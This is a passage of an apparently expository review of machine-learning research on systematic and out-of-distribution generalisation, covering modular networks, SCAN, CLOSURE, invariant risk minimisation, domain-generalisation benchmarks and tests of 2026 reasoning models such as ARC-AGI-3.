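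The evidence from Atari is less consistent than Liu and colleagues suggest. They tested how well graph networks predict movement in eight games from a different starting point than in training, and reported significant improvements in six. By their listed p-values, only five meet the usual 5% threshold, and the difference in Boxing could easily be chance. They also proved that a codebook makes a network less sensitive to noise in its messages, but the proof assumes i.i.d. data, so it can't by itself explain gains on changed data.

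Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a shared vocabulary is less useful if the modules haven't specialised. It therefore doesn't remove the need to solve the specialisation problem that Mittal and colleagues identified a year later.

### Evidence from other groups

*Learning to Combine Top-Down and Bottom-Up Signals in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), another extension co-authored by Bengio, arranges the modules in layers and also reports better results on longer sequences and bouncing balls. The positive results described here for RIMs and its extensions therefore come from overlapping teams, who chose both the tasks and the networks to compare against.

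Other researchers have found benefits from modules in different designs. Ruis and Lake (2022), in *Improving Systematic Generalization Through Modularity and Augmentation*, split the task of following written commands in a grid world into parts such as perception and navigation. With extra training examples, their network produced exactly the right sequence of actions more often than earlier networks on two difficult tests, with gains of 70% and 40%. They still describe systematic generalisation as very difficult, even in a simple world. D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021), in *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, found that the degree of modularity matters a great deal when networks answer questions about images, especially in the part of the network that first processes the image.

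These studies support the value of a good division of labour, but they don't replicate RIMs, because the designers decided in advance what the modules were for. Their systems are closer to Mittal and colleagues' ideal models than to a network that has to discover its own modules.

### Do mixture-of-experts models count?

Many large language models already contain something like modules. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each word or piece of a word to only a few of them. The model can therefore have many more weights than it uses at any one moment. RIMs similarly activates only some of its modules.

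The commercial success of mixture-of-experts models is weak evidence for Bengio's argument, because developers may use them only to save computation. The experts also lack much of what defines RIMs. They don't keep their own states over time, and communication between them isn't limited to a narrow channel, since their outputs go into a shared state that all later layers can read.

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model do not necessarily specialise. Mittal and colleagues note that the gains of such systems might come from specialisation or from something else, such as easier optimisation. Developers often train the router to spread work evenly so that it doesn't rely on only a few experts, but an even spread doesn't show that the experts specialise, because a router that chose at random would produce one too. A mixture-of-experts model would support the case for modularity only if it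 handled changed data better than an ordinary model with similar training and similar accuracy on familiar data. It would also have to lose that advantage when researchers disrupted the specialisation of its experts.

### Modules that no single neuron reveals

Researchers who look for modules in ordinary networks usually check whether individual neurons specialise. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that this misses much of the structure. Suppose one process in a network needs the number $a$ and another needs $b$. If one neuron stores $a+b$ and another stores $a-b$, both processes depend on both neurons, so damaging either neuron harms both processes. But someone who knows how the numbers are stored can still remove $a$ without changing $b$.

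Saha and colleagues search for hidden modular arrangements by mathematically recombining the neurons' activity into components. They then test whether removing one component harms one task but not another, and whether removing a second component does the reverse. A higher score on this test means a cleaner separation. They applied the method to recurrent networks that had learned 11 simple cognitive tasks, focusing on two tasks with no computations in common.

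| How the researchers divide the network's activity | Networks with one-sided units (softplus) | Networks with S-shaped units (tanh) |
|---|---|---|
| By individual neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| By rotated combinations of neurons | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| By more general linear combinations | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The two columns differ in the function each unit applies to its input. The networks in the last column have no modules when judged by single neurons, but combinations of neurons show substantial separation. Saha and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger models, where they could separate a picture's content from its artistic style in image networks, and grammar from meaning in language models. In these models, they tested whether each component could be used to find matching pictures or sentences, but not whether removing it harmed performance.

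The result weakens one argument for designing modules into networks. If ordinary training already separates different functions, a network without designed modules may mix them together less than it appears to. However, the researchers had to specify which two functions to look for, and they leave open whether this kind of structure improves generalisation. Their test also measures whether a network separates functions, not whether it reuses them, so a network that had learned addition twice could do very well on it.

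## Can networks recombine known parts and find what stays stable?

A network that keeps its functions separate still has to combine them in ways that never occurred in training and rely on patterns that will still hold in a new setting. Researchers mostly study these two abilities separately. Goyal and Bengio cite both lines of work as evidence of what current methods lack, and say that people would find the recombination questions easy.

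### Why "jump" is harder than "turn left"

In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017), Lake and Baroni introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 short commands that each stand for exactly one sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turning left twice, jumping once and walking three times. They trained recurrent networks on some of the commands and tested them on others. The results depended heavily on how they divided the commands between training and testing.

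| Commands in training | Commands in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| All that take up to 22 actions | Those that take 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" alone, and everything without it | "Turn left" combined with other words | 90.3% |
| "Jump" alone, and everything without it | "Jump" combined with other words | 1.2% |

On the random split, one network trained on only 4% of the commands, rather than 80%, still got about 93% of the rest right. The last two rows differ because "walk left" also begins with a left turn, so the network practises that action in many longer sequences. In training, the jumping action is paired only with the command "jump" on its own.

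This test may seem unfair, because nothing in the training data shows that "jump" combines with "twice" in the way "walk" does, and a language could have a word that people only use alone. Assuming that "jump" works like "walk" takes an inductive bias, and Lake and Baroni acknowledge that the task may be too opaque for a network. They added some combined commands with "jump" to the training data. With 8 of these, the best network got 38% of the others right, with 16 it got 78%, and with 32 it got 88%. So the network can learn the pattern, but it needs dozens of examples and still doesn't apply it as a general rule. In the "turn left" experiment, one network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

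### The same modules in a tree and in a chain

Modules are one way to supply the missing bias. Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Generalization*, tested them on pictures of five scattered letters and digits, with questions such as whether there is an A to the left of a B. Thirty-six characters and four relations give 5,040 possible questions. In the hardest version, each character had only one partner during training, so a network might see questions about A and B but never about A and C. Networks trained on 144 questions, each with thousands of pictures, and were tested on the other 4,896.

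Of two general-purpose networks, FiLM got 35% of the answers wrong and MAC got 14% wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. A network of three modules made almost no errors. One module looked for the A, another for the B, and the third used both results to check the letters' positions.

But the same modules did barely better than chance when the researchers connected them in a chain, with the module for B receiving the output of the module for A. The chain performed well when training included every pair. It probably did poorly on pairs left out of training because the second module in a chain can learn responses to particular pairs, whereas in the first layout, a tree, neither search module receives anything about the other character. Jarvis and colleagues' work on specialisation is consistent with this explanation, since their modules also needed protection from misleading inputs.

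The researchers had chosen the tree themselves. They then let the network learn whether to use the tree or the chain, with two designs of module and different starting probabilities. These are the results for the hardest version:

| Tree's probability at the start | First design: tree's probability at the end | First design: errors | Second design: tree's probability at the end | Second design: errors |
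|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 31.9% | 0% | 47.5% |
| 50% | 56% | 1.6% | 94% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 96% | 0.2% | 100% | 0.4% |

When the tree layout started with a probability of 10%, the model never learned to use it, because nothing in the training data counts against the chain layout. Even 10% is a generous starting point, since Bahdanau and colleagues point out that a harder task would have exponentially many possible layouts.

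In another experiment, they supplied the tree but let the network learn which word each module should handle. With one partner per character, it got 27% of the answers wrong, twice as many as MAC. With two partners, it got 2.8% wrong, and nine of its ten runs were almost perfect, while MAC got 9.2% wrong. With 18 partners, both got less than 1% wrong. The tree was of little use until the data contained some variety, but then it helped the network learn much more from a small amount of variety. Goyal and Bengio expect a good inductive bias to behave this way, although people had to supply part of this one.

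MAC also found a good solution in 3 of 15 runs on the hardest version. In those runs, some of its units had specialised in the first character and others in the second. An ordinary network can therefore learn to divide the work correctly, but whether it does depends partly on chance.

### Correct programs, wrong answers

CLEVR is a large set of computer-generated questions about pictures of coloured shapes, and several systems answer 97% to 99% of them correctly. *CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) combines CLEVR's phrases in new ways. CLEVR includes phrases like "the same size as the brown cube" and questions that compare two objects, but it never puts such a phrase in a comparison. Two of the seven CLOSURE tests do this, and the others put similar phrases into longer descriptions or join them with "and" or "or".

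These are the results that Bengio, a co-author, presented in December 2019. The hybrid's weakness was in writing programs, but even systems that received correct ones had trouble:

| System | One comparison test | One "or" test | The "and" test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 66.2% | 34.4% | 41.4% |
| MAC | 65.3% | 75.2% | 63.7% |
| Hybrid that writes its own programs | 96.1% | 69.5% | 33.3% |
| Older modules, with correct programs | 90.7% | 44.8% | 64.9% |
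| New modules, with correct programs | 98.5% | 91.5% | 86.3% |

In the last two rows, a program determines which neural modules the system uses and how it connects them. The older modules pass each other a large grid of numbers that keeps the layout of the picture. They worked in familiar arrangements but often failed in new ones. The newer modules pass only a short list of numbers. They differ in other ways too, but follow-up experiments suggest that shortening what the modules pass matters most. This fairly directly supports Bengio's idea that a narrow channel makes modules easier to recombine.

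The researchers also trained some of the systems on 36 examples of each kind of new question. MAC improved from 65% to 81% on the same comparison test and from 64% to 93% on the "and" test. The hybrid reached almost 100% on six of the seven tests without seeing the correct programs. It reached only 51% on the "and" test because its search never tried the right kind of program. When the researchers supplied the programs, it got everything right. Explicit programs therefore allow very fast adaptation if the system can find them.

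### Practice at learning new words

Six years after SCAN, *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) showed that an ordinary Transformer could learn to recombine words if its training required it. Lake and Baroni trained a small one, with 1.4 million parameters, on 100,000 tiny invented languages. In each language, the network saw 14 examples and then had to interpret new phrases. If "dax" meant a red circle, "wif" a green one, and "dax fep" three red circles, then "wif fep" should mean three green ones. In the next language, "fep" might mean something else, so memorising meanings would not help, and the network had to learn to work them out from the examples.

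On one such language, 25 people gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time, and the best of ten trained networks did so 82.4% of the time. The human score suggests that people don't do this effortlessly. *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalization in a situated agent* (2019) also notes that human reasoning is often not perfectly systematic.

For SCAN, Lake and Baroni used a simpler version of the method, in which they kept swapping the meanings of words. With the same type of network, the error rate on the "jump" test fell from 99.3% with standard training to 0.2%. But the error rate was 100% on commands that needed longer sequences of actions than those in training, and on three kinds of new sentence structure in another test.

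This counts against the view that recombination requires purpose-built modules or explicit symbols. It doesn't show that a network can succeed without the right assumptions, because the researchers built these into the training tasks. Swapping the meanings of "jump" and "walk" teaches the network that the two words behave alike, which the original training data left open. Lake and Baroni say the method works when a new task resembles the training tasks, but won't by itself let a standard network handle tasks unlike them. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports a similar success with new combinations of colours and animals, again after practice on related tasks.

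### Is there a built-in conflict?

Li (2022), in *On a Built-in Conflict between Deep Learning and Systematic Generalization*, argues that networks struggle to recombine known parts because of the way they learn. In the earlier example, where the training pictures contain red cubes and both red and blue balls, a network that has to name each object's colour and shape learns colour first because it is easier. It can then use colour as a shortcut to shape, labelling every blue object a ball and checking shape only for red ones. This fits every training picture and takes less work than learning a full shape detector, but the network will label every blue cube a ball.

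Li makes this into a theorem. Let $f$ and $g$ be two possible networks, and assume that training never favours $g$ over $f$ if

$$g(x_a)=g(x_b)\;\Rightarrow\;f(x_a)=f(x_b)\quad\text{for all inputs }x_a,x_b$$

Under this assumption, training selects the network that makes fewer distinctions. Suppose a network answers "blue cube", a new combination, for some pictures. Another network could give those pictures a familiar answer instead and still make every distinction that training requires. Training would select the second network because it makes fewer distinctions, so no new combination would ever appear as an answer.

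To test the idea, Li combined pairs of pictures, such as a garment and a digit, and had networks name both. Li trained the networks on half of the 100 possible label pairs and tested them on the other half, varying how many layers the two answers shared. In all the standard types of network, including Transformers, accuracy on the new pairs was higher when the answers shared no hidden layers than when they shared all of them.

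The experiments are more convincing than the theorem, which assumes most of what it proves. Li accepts that the assumption may not hold strictly, and networks clearly can produce new combinations, since they produced thousands in SCAN's random split. The result also doesn't conflict with Goyal and Bengio's wish for reusable rules, because Li's networks reuse the answer to one question as a shortcut to another, rather than reusing a rule.

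### When the goal doesn't spell out the actions

A SCAN command contains the whole solution, so the network only has to translate it, whereas a driver at a road block knows the destination but has to work out the turns. In *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (September 2026), Qi, Ye and Bian argued that most tests don't require a network to work out a solution in this way. They also argued that many tests use parts that hardly affect each other, or treat greater length as the main sign of difficulty.

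Their alternative is a puzzle with two 6 × 6 boards of digits. The network has to find moves that turn the first board into the second, such as shifting a row or rotating a block of four cells. Any sequence that works counts as correct. Because the moves overlap, one can undo part of another.

Qi and colleagues trained seven Transformers on 30 million puzzles with up to nine moves. The largest had 88 million parameters.

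| Puzzles in the test | Solved by the largest model |
|---|---|
| New puzzles made in the same way as the training ones | 79.6% |
| Puzzles with more interaction between moves | 55.3% |
| The same, but only those with 5 to 8 moves | 54.3% |
| The same, but only those with 9 to 12 moves | 15.8% |
| Moves kept to separate parts of the board | 78.4% |
| All moves supplied except the last | 65.3% |

The third row shows that length isn't the whole problem, since the model had trained on solutions of that length. Keeping the moves apart removed nearly all of the drop. Qi and colleagues say that supplying most of the solution did too, but this is true only when the model gets eight attempts, with which it solves 78.4%.

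The models were small and trained only on this puzzle, so the results are weak evidence about large language models. Bengio's best argument for slow reasoning is that a small change, such as a locked door, may require a completely new plan. A network could master commands like "jump twice" and still be unable to make such a plan, so a good SCAN score would not prove that it can reason this way.

### Cows on the beach

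*A Short Survey of Systematic Generalization* (Li, 2022) contrasts recombining known parts with invariant risk minimisation (IRM). A network that recombines parts has to keep all of them, because one that ignored colour would never recognise a blue cube. IRM instead tries to keep only the features that predict well everywhere.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses cows and camels as an example. Most photographs of cows show green pastures and most photographs of camels show deserts, so a network may learn to classify the landscape and then fail to recognize a cow on a beach. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass, and 90% in another's. This difference suggests that grass is an unreliable way to identify cows. Pooling and shuffling the photographs removes the evidence of this difference, which is why Bottou objects to shuffling.

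IRM splits the network into two parts. $\Phi$ turns a picture into a description, and $w$ makes a prediction from that description. Let $R^e$ be the average loss in environment $e$. The objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{such that } w \text{ minimises } R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\text{ over all }\bar w,\text{ for every } e$$

The condition requires the same $w$ to be best in every training environment. It fails if the description includes grass, because the best $w$ then differs between the two countries. If the description includes only the animal's shape, one $w$ can be best in both.

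Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task was to say whether a digit was 5 or higher, but they reversed a random quarter of the labels, so shape matched the label only 75% of the time. Colour matched the label in 80% of pictures in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test pictures.

| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in the test |
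|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

Ordinary training relied on colour and did much worse than guessing once the link reversed. IRM did nearly as well as the network that never saw the colours. It could do this because somebody had sorted the pictures into two environments, and real data may not come sorted that way.

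### Where the method breaks down

The condition in the objective is too hard to enforce directly, so the practical version, IRMv1, replaces it with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\;\sum_e\left[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R^e(w\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\Phi$ makes the whole prediction, and $w$ is a number that multiplies it. The penalty is zero if scaling the prediction slightly up or down would not improve it in any environment. $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty counts.

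A simplified version of the coloured digits shows how it works. Colour, shape and label are each +1 or −1, and the loss is squared error. The best prediction from colour alone is 0.6 times the colour in the first environment and 0.8 times in the second. Using 0.7 in both gives a total loss of 1.02, but also adds a penalty. The best prediction from shape is 0.5 times the shape in both environments, with a total loss of 1.50 and no penalty. At $\lambda=20$, the penalty raises the total for colour to 1.80, so predicting from shape gives the lower total.

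Suppose only 10% of the labels are reversed. Predicting 0.625 times the shape plus 0.331 times the colour has no penalty in either environment, however large $\lambda$ is. Its loss is about 0.30 in one and 0.24 in the other, lower than the 0.36 from shape alone, so IRMv1 chooses it. When the colours switch in the test, its loss rises to 0.76. Its yes-or-no answers still follow shape, so the higher loss comes from its confidence in them. The original condition would have ruled this prediction out, but the penalty depends only on the prediction's overall scale.

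*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports that IRMv1 also fails in experiments with coloured digits, most clearly when colour is the stable feature and the digit isn't. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), IRM never did better than ordinary training on two other arrangements of coloured digits, although a network that saw only grey digits worked perfectly. Arjovsky and colleagues' guarantee covers only linear models and requires more environments as the model grows. They tried to extend it to nonlinear networks but couldn't.

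Even a perfect version would do only part of what Bengio wants. It would discard information about which side of the road people drive on, because that varies between countries, but Bengio wants the learner to keep it as a variable.

### Ordinary training, carefully tuned

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had co-written the IRM paper, later compared IRM with other methods on more realistic data. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), they trained 45,900 networks with nine methods on seven image datasets. One dataset, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained on three of these styles and tested on the fourth, repeating this with each style as the test set.

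They found that ordinary training, which simply minimises the average error over all the pooled pictures, was as good as the best methods available. It also beat the best earlier results they list for four of the datasets:

| Dataset | Best earlier result | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| PACS | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 75.9% | 77.4% |
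| Office-Home (everyday objects in four styles) | 65.5% | 67.5% |

The gains over earlier work are partly due to a larger network, since most previous studies of PACS and VLCS had used a smaller one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also randomly cropped, recoloured and mirrored the pictures in all the datasets except the digit ones. This adds variety, but it also builds in assumptions, and turning some training pictures grey, for example, assumes that colour shouldn't matter much. Goyal and Bengio describe inductive biases as "training data in disguise", and this is the reverse case, in which the training data supplies an inductive bias.

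The comparison also exposed a weakness in how earlier studies chose each method's settings, such as $\lambda$ in IRMv1. It isn't clear how to choose these settings without data from the new environment. Choosing by accuracy on held-out pictures from the training environments assumes that the new environment will be similar. Some earlier papers didn't explain how they chose, so they may have used the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random settings for each method and used the same three ways of choosing among them.

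The result supports the scaling view more than Bengio's, but it isn't a fair test of every kind of change. In six of the seven datasets, the style of the pictures changes but the relation between a picture and its label doesn't, so a sketch of a dog is still labelled a dog. Arjovsky and colleagues had predicted that ordinary training would often do well on such problems. They expected IRM to help more when the label isn't simply a person's judgement of the picture, such as when a network predicts a biopsy result from an X-ray. The blood test that actually detected whether someone was a student is closer to that case, and more data from the same patients and students would not have fixed it.

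The comparison is also from 2020, and its networks are far smaller than the leading models of 2026, which were trained on much more varied data. It shows that methods designed to find stable features did not yet perform well enough on realistic pictures to justify their extra complexity. It can't show how well today's models handle real changes in distribution.

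## Do today's reasoning language models hold up on changed problems?

The leading language models of 2026 contain little of the structure that Goyal and Bengio proposed. They have soft attention but, as far as is publicly known, no built-in causal graph or workspace, and no modules that each learn one rule. Their deliberate reasoning comes from training on problems whose answers a program can check. They are therefore the main test of whether such reasoning is enough to cope with changed situations or whether the proposed structure is also needed.

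A problem may be longer or harder than anything in training, or it may be a familiar problem with some details changed. The world may also change while the model is acting in it. Bengio started from this last case, and researchers have tested it least.

### What is new to a model that has read most public text?

Lake and Baroni knew the command "jump twice" was new to the networks they tested because they had kept it out of the training data. Nobody can be this sure that a problem is new to a leading language model, because developers rarely publish the training text and also train the models on large numbers of problems that nobody outside the company has seen.

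Even a complete copy of the training data would not fully settle whether a problem is out-of-distribution for a model. A search could find exact copies of the question, but a translation, a paraphrase or another problem with the same solution would also have prepared the model. A distribution can also give probability to examples that never appeared in the data. There are about $10^{24}$ ways to pair two twelve-digit numbers, so a randomly chosen sum of this size has almost certainly never appeared anywhere, yet few people would call it out-of-distribution for a model trained on millions of other sums. The blue cubes were a clear case because their source could never produce one, but it is much harder to name a combination of ideas that human writers could never produce.

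This uncertainty makes some arguments circular. A sceptic can say that a model succeeded because its training data must have included something similar, or that it failed because the problem was new. A supporter of scaling can blame the same failure on missing data and expect the next model to succeed.

Researchers can partly avoid the problem by training a small model on data they control. They then know exactly what is new to the model, but they learn little about large models. Alternatively, they can give the best models freshly written questions, invented games or problems that no human has solved. These tests rule out a memorised answer, but they don't show how much the tasks differ from the model's training data.

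### Longer solutions

The first kind of change is what *Bridging Reasoning to Learning* calls complexity out-of-distribution, where test problems need more complex solutions than any in training. The length of the question doesn't matter. A long row of identical letters is trivial to process, while a short logic puzzle may take many steps. Formally, the complexity of getting from a problem $x$ to its answer $y$ is the length of the shortest program $q$ that does it on a universal computer $U$:

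$$K(y\mid x)=\min\{|q|:U(x,q)=y\}$$

A model generalises in this sense if it still performs well when

$$K(y_{\text{test}}\mid x_{\text{test}})>\max_{\text{train}}K(y_{\text{train}}\mid x_{\text{train}})$$

No algorithm can compute $K$ in general. The formula also fits the paper's own examples badly, because one short program can multiply numbers of any size, even though larger numbers take more steps. The intended measure is closer to the number of steps, which the experiments use as a practical substitute.

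For GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the researchers counted the arithmetic operations in the human-written solution. For two sets of competition problems, AIME and Omni-MATH, they used the length of the written solution. On all three, models got fewer answers right as the solutions got longer. Accuracy fell more slowly for two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, than for models such as GPT-4o that answered without long reasoning. The researchers take this as support for the idea that reinforcement learning teaches models to use more computation on harder problems.

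This is weaker evidence about changed distributions than it looks. If a model gets each operation right 95% of the time, it will solve 90% of problems with two operations and 66% of those with eight, even if every length is equally familiar to it. A slower decline in accuracy as problems get longer may only mean that the model makes fewer slips or catches more of them. The researchers also didn't know how long the solutions in the models' training data were, so they couldn't tell which test problems needed longer ones. The models they tested are now far behind the best ones.

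The paper also argues that more training data can't solve the problem, because someone can always construct a test that needs a longer solution. That argument holds if the model learns a separate response for each length, but a model that learns a step it can repeat doesn't need examples of the longer solutions. The argument therefore depends on whether ordinary training finds such a step.

### Learning a long route from short ones

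Reasoning did hold up in a small setting where the researchers controlled all the data. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied a task that resembles finding the end of a railway line, with two separate lines of twelve stations each. The network receives the 22 direct connections in random order and a starting station, and must name the last station on that station's line. It may write down other stations first, but its reward depends only on its final answer.

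The researchers trained a single-layer Transformer on starting points at most four stops from the terminus, then tested it on journeys of up to eleven stops. It solved every test case by moving one stop at a time. A similar network trained on all distances got 99.3% correct.

Ran-Milo and colleagues also proved, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, that no Transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the task for lines of every length if it must answer at once. This supports one part of Bengio's case, that some problems have to be worked through in sequence.

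Training failed when the researchers left out the easy examples. Suppose, with invented figures, that a half-trained network picks the correct next station 70% of the time, and that after a wrong step it ends up somewhere random and has a 50% chance of naming the right terminus. It then succeeds 74.5% of the time from two stops away and 50.001% of the time from thirty. If it improves to picking the correct next station 80% of the time, its success rate rises to 82% from two stops away, but only to 50.06% from thirty. A network trained only on long journeys therefore gets almost no signal that its steps have improved.

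A theorem in the paper makes this precise for a simplified network. If every training example requires covering at least a fixed fraction of the line, the network's behaviour hardly changes until it has trained for a time exponential in the line's length. If enough examples are only a few stops from the end, the required time grows only polynomially, and the network learns a step that works from any distance.

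The same condition mattered for two ordinary language models with three billion parameters each. They had to determine whether one variable was 0 or 1 from a shuffled list of equations in which variables depended on each other. All the test problems had dependency chains of 14 links.

| Chains in the training problems | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 14 links only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| 1 to 14 links | 96.2% | 99.3% |
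| 1 to 9 links | 91.6% | 98.6% |

Guessing gets half of these problems right, so training only on the hardest ones taught the models almost nothing. Training on shorter chains worked, even though it included none of the length used in the test. Training only on very easy problems wasn't enough, so the models needed a range of difficulty. Ran-Milo and colleagues also kept the number of difficulty levels equal and still found a large benefit from including easy ones, so variety alone doesn't explain the result.

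These results suggest that the right training data matters more than the right architecture. Bengio has worked on training data too, co-writing the 2009 paper *Curriculum Learning* on training networks with easier examples first. But the change tested here was mild. The eleventh stop follows the same rule as the fourth, and the neural network in the railway test had seen every station before. No stations were closed, and the meaning of a connection stayed the same.

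Even a correct step can be a problem if a model has to repeat it often enough. Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, considers a single unbroken chain of reasoning of length $L$. Let $\rho$ be the probability of the right conclusion minus that of the wrong one. If each step preserves at most a share $\eta<1$ of the information that separates the two, then

$$\rho(L)<\rho_0\,\eta^{L}$$

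With $\eta=0.99$, an initial advantage of 0.9 would fall to 0.1 after about 220 steps. Liao concludes that long reasoning needs breaks where the model consolidates what it has established.

The theorem assumes the steady loss, and the exponential follows almost directly from that assumption. It also excludes backtracking and outside checks, although reasoning models do go back over their work. In the railway task, training can make the chance of a wrong step as small as one likes. The advice about breaks is still sensible, and something like it made a large difference in games.

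### Easy questions, asked again

Altering familiar problems used to be a standard way to expose weaknesses in language models. In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the names and numbers in school maths problems and found that the models of the time got fewer right, and fewer still when a problem contained an irrelevant detail. Such results suggested that models had partly learned the test questions rather than the arithmetic.

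A newer test, *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), covers the models of late 2026 with 544 questions that most people find easy. For example, a model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, or name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families, each with one original and three variations. The variations change the wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

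The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. All five scored 100% when they only had to succeed once in several tries, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variations in a family. Scores on this stricter measure ranged from about 19% to 92.4% across the 18 models, and Faisal attributes the highest to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

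Part of the drop from 97% to 86% is simple arithmetic. If a model gets each answer right with probability $p$ and its mistakes are random, then over $k$ answers

$$P(\text{at least one right})=1-(1-p)^k,\qquad P(\text{all right})=p^k$$

With $p=0.97$ and $k=4$, the first is practically 100% and the second is 89%. A model could therefore lose most of those points even if changing a question made no difference. Because the strict score both repeats questions and changes them, it can't show that the changes caused the drop. But it does show that these models are less dependable on easy questions than their single-try scores suggest.

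The choice of questions also lowers the scores. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. A random sample of equally easy questions would probably produce fewer mistakes. On the other hand, the exam includes only eight questions about causes and hypothetical situations, the subject closest to Bengio's concerns.

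Questions that depend on seeing account for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less on these than on questions about text and symbols. If a model misreads the letters on the neon sign, it can reason correctly and still get the answer wrong. This shows why System 2 needs good System 1 abilities, as Bengio suspected.

Today's reasoning models no longer fail badly when someone rewords a simple question. Their remaining weakness is inconsistency, mostly in perception. An error rate of a few percent may still be too high for a program that sorts invoices unattended.

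### Proofs that nobody had written

Open problems in mathematics test the opposite extreme. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was in Lean, so a computer could check every step. Kelly and colleagues cite a proof of the generalised version as an example of models at their best. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks of points and lines, a few months earlier.

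These results are the best available evidence against the suspicion that models only repeat what they have read. Nobody had written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so no model could have memorised one. The training data surely contained many of the definitions, theorems and techniques involved, but someone or something still had to combine them in a way that generations of mathematicians had missed. This is recombination of known parts at a far higher level than "jump twice".

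It is less clear how much of the work the model did. Zvi Mowshowitz reported that month that Alpöge had described guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Choosing the initial direction may have been the hardest part for a model to do alone.

A checker also lets a model succeed at mathematics even if most of its attempts fail. By the formula above, a model that finds a valid proof in only 1% of its attempts has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one in 500 attempts, and Lean can pick out the valid one. An agent in an unfamiliar city usually has neither 500 attempts nor a program that identifies the right one in advance. Mathematical discovery shows the best a model can do, while Kelly and colleagues measure how often it falls short on easy questions, so a model can do very well on the first and imperfectly on the second.

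Mathematics also lacks the kind of change that Bengio began with. Its rules stay the same while the model works, and a problem's statement contains all the conditions that matter. A driver at a road block must notice that something has changed, update a belief about the street and then find a new route. The proofs are strong evidence that models can do a version of the last step, working out distant consequences from known rules, but they provide little evidence about whether models can do the first two.

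The result mostly counts against Goyal and Bengio's architecture, since Claude's only known workspace is the one it learned in training. The result fits better with Bengio's idea of an artificial mathematician, which pairs intuition with strict checking.

### Games without instructions

GPT-5.6 Sol could settle a famous conjecture but did badly at the simple puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3, a test published in March 2026. People can solve all of these games. Earlier versions of the test showed a system a few worked examples of a puzzle. The new version, as described on ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, tests whether agents can adapt to unfamiliar interactive environments. Nobody tells the agent the rules or the goal, so it has to find out what its actions do, guess what counts as winning and plan accordingly.

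This is much closer to the situation in Bengio's argument than a written exam is, because the agent's actions determine what it sees next. It also separates two possible reasons a model might fail, reasoning badly about unfamiliar rules and forgetting what it had already worked out.

In this case forgetting was a large part of the problem. Scores tripled when OpenAI ran the games with software that kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and used compaction, which shortens a long history. With this setup, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. In August, NVIDIA (2026) raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100% by running it inside a larger system that manages its context, tools and memory.

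ARC Prize, which organises the test, found a similar effect with GPT-6 Astra (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). It compared a standard setup, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, with one that preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long histories. It also varied how much reasoning the model was set to do.

| Reasoning effort | Score with chosen notes | Cost | Score with preserved reasoning | Cost |
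|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Very high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The second column is some of the most direct evidence for Bengio's central claim. More deliberation raised the score by 24 points with the same model and the same unfamiliar games. It also lowered the cost, because the model needed fewer actions when it thought longer. With its reasoning preserved, however, the model did about equally well at every level of deliberation shown, so extra thinking in the standard setup may have partly made up for lost memory.

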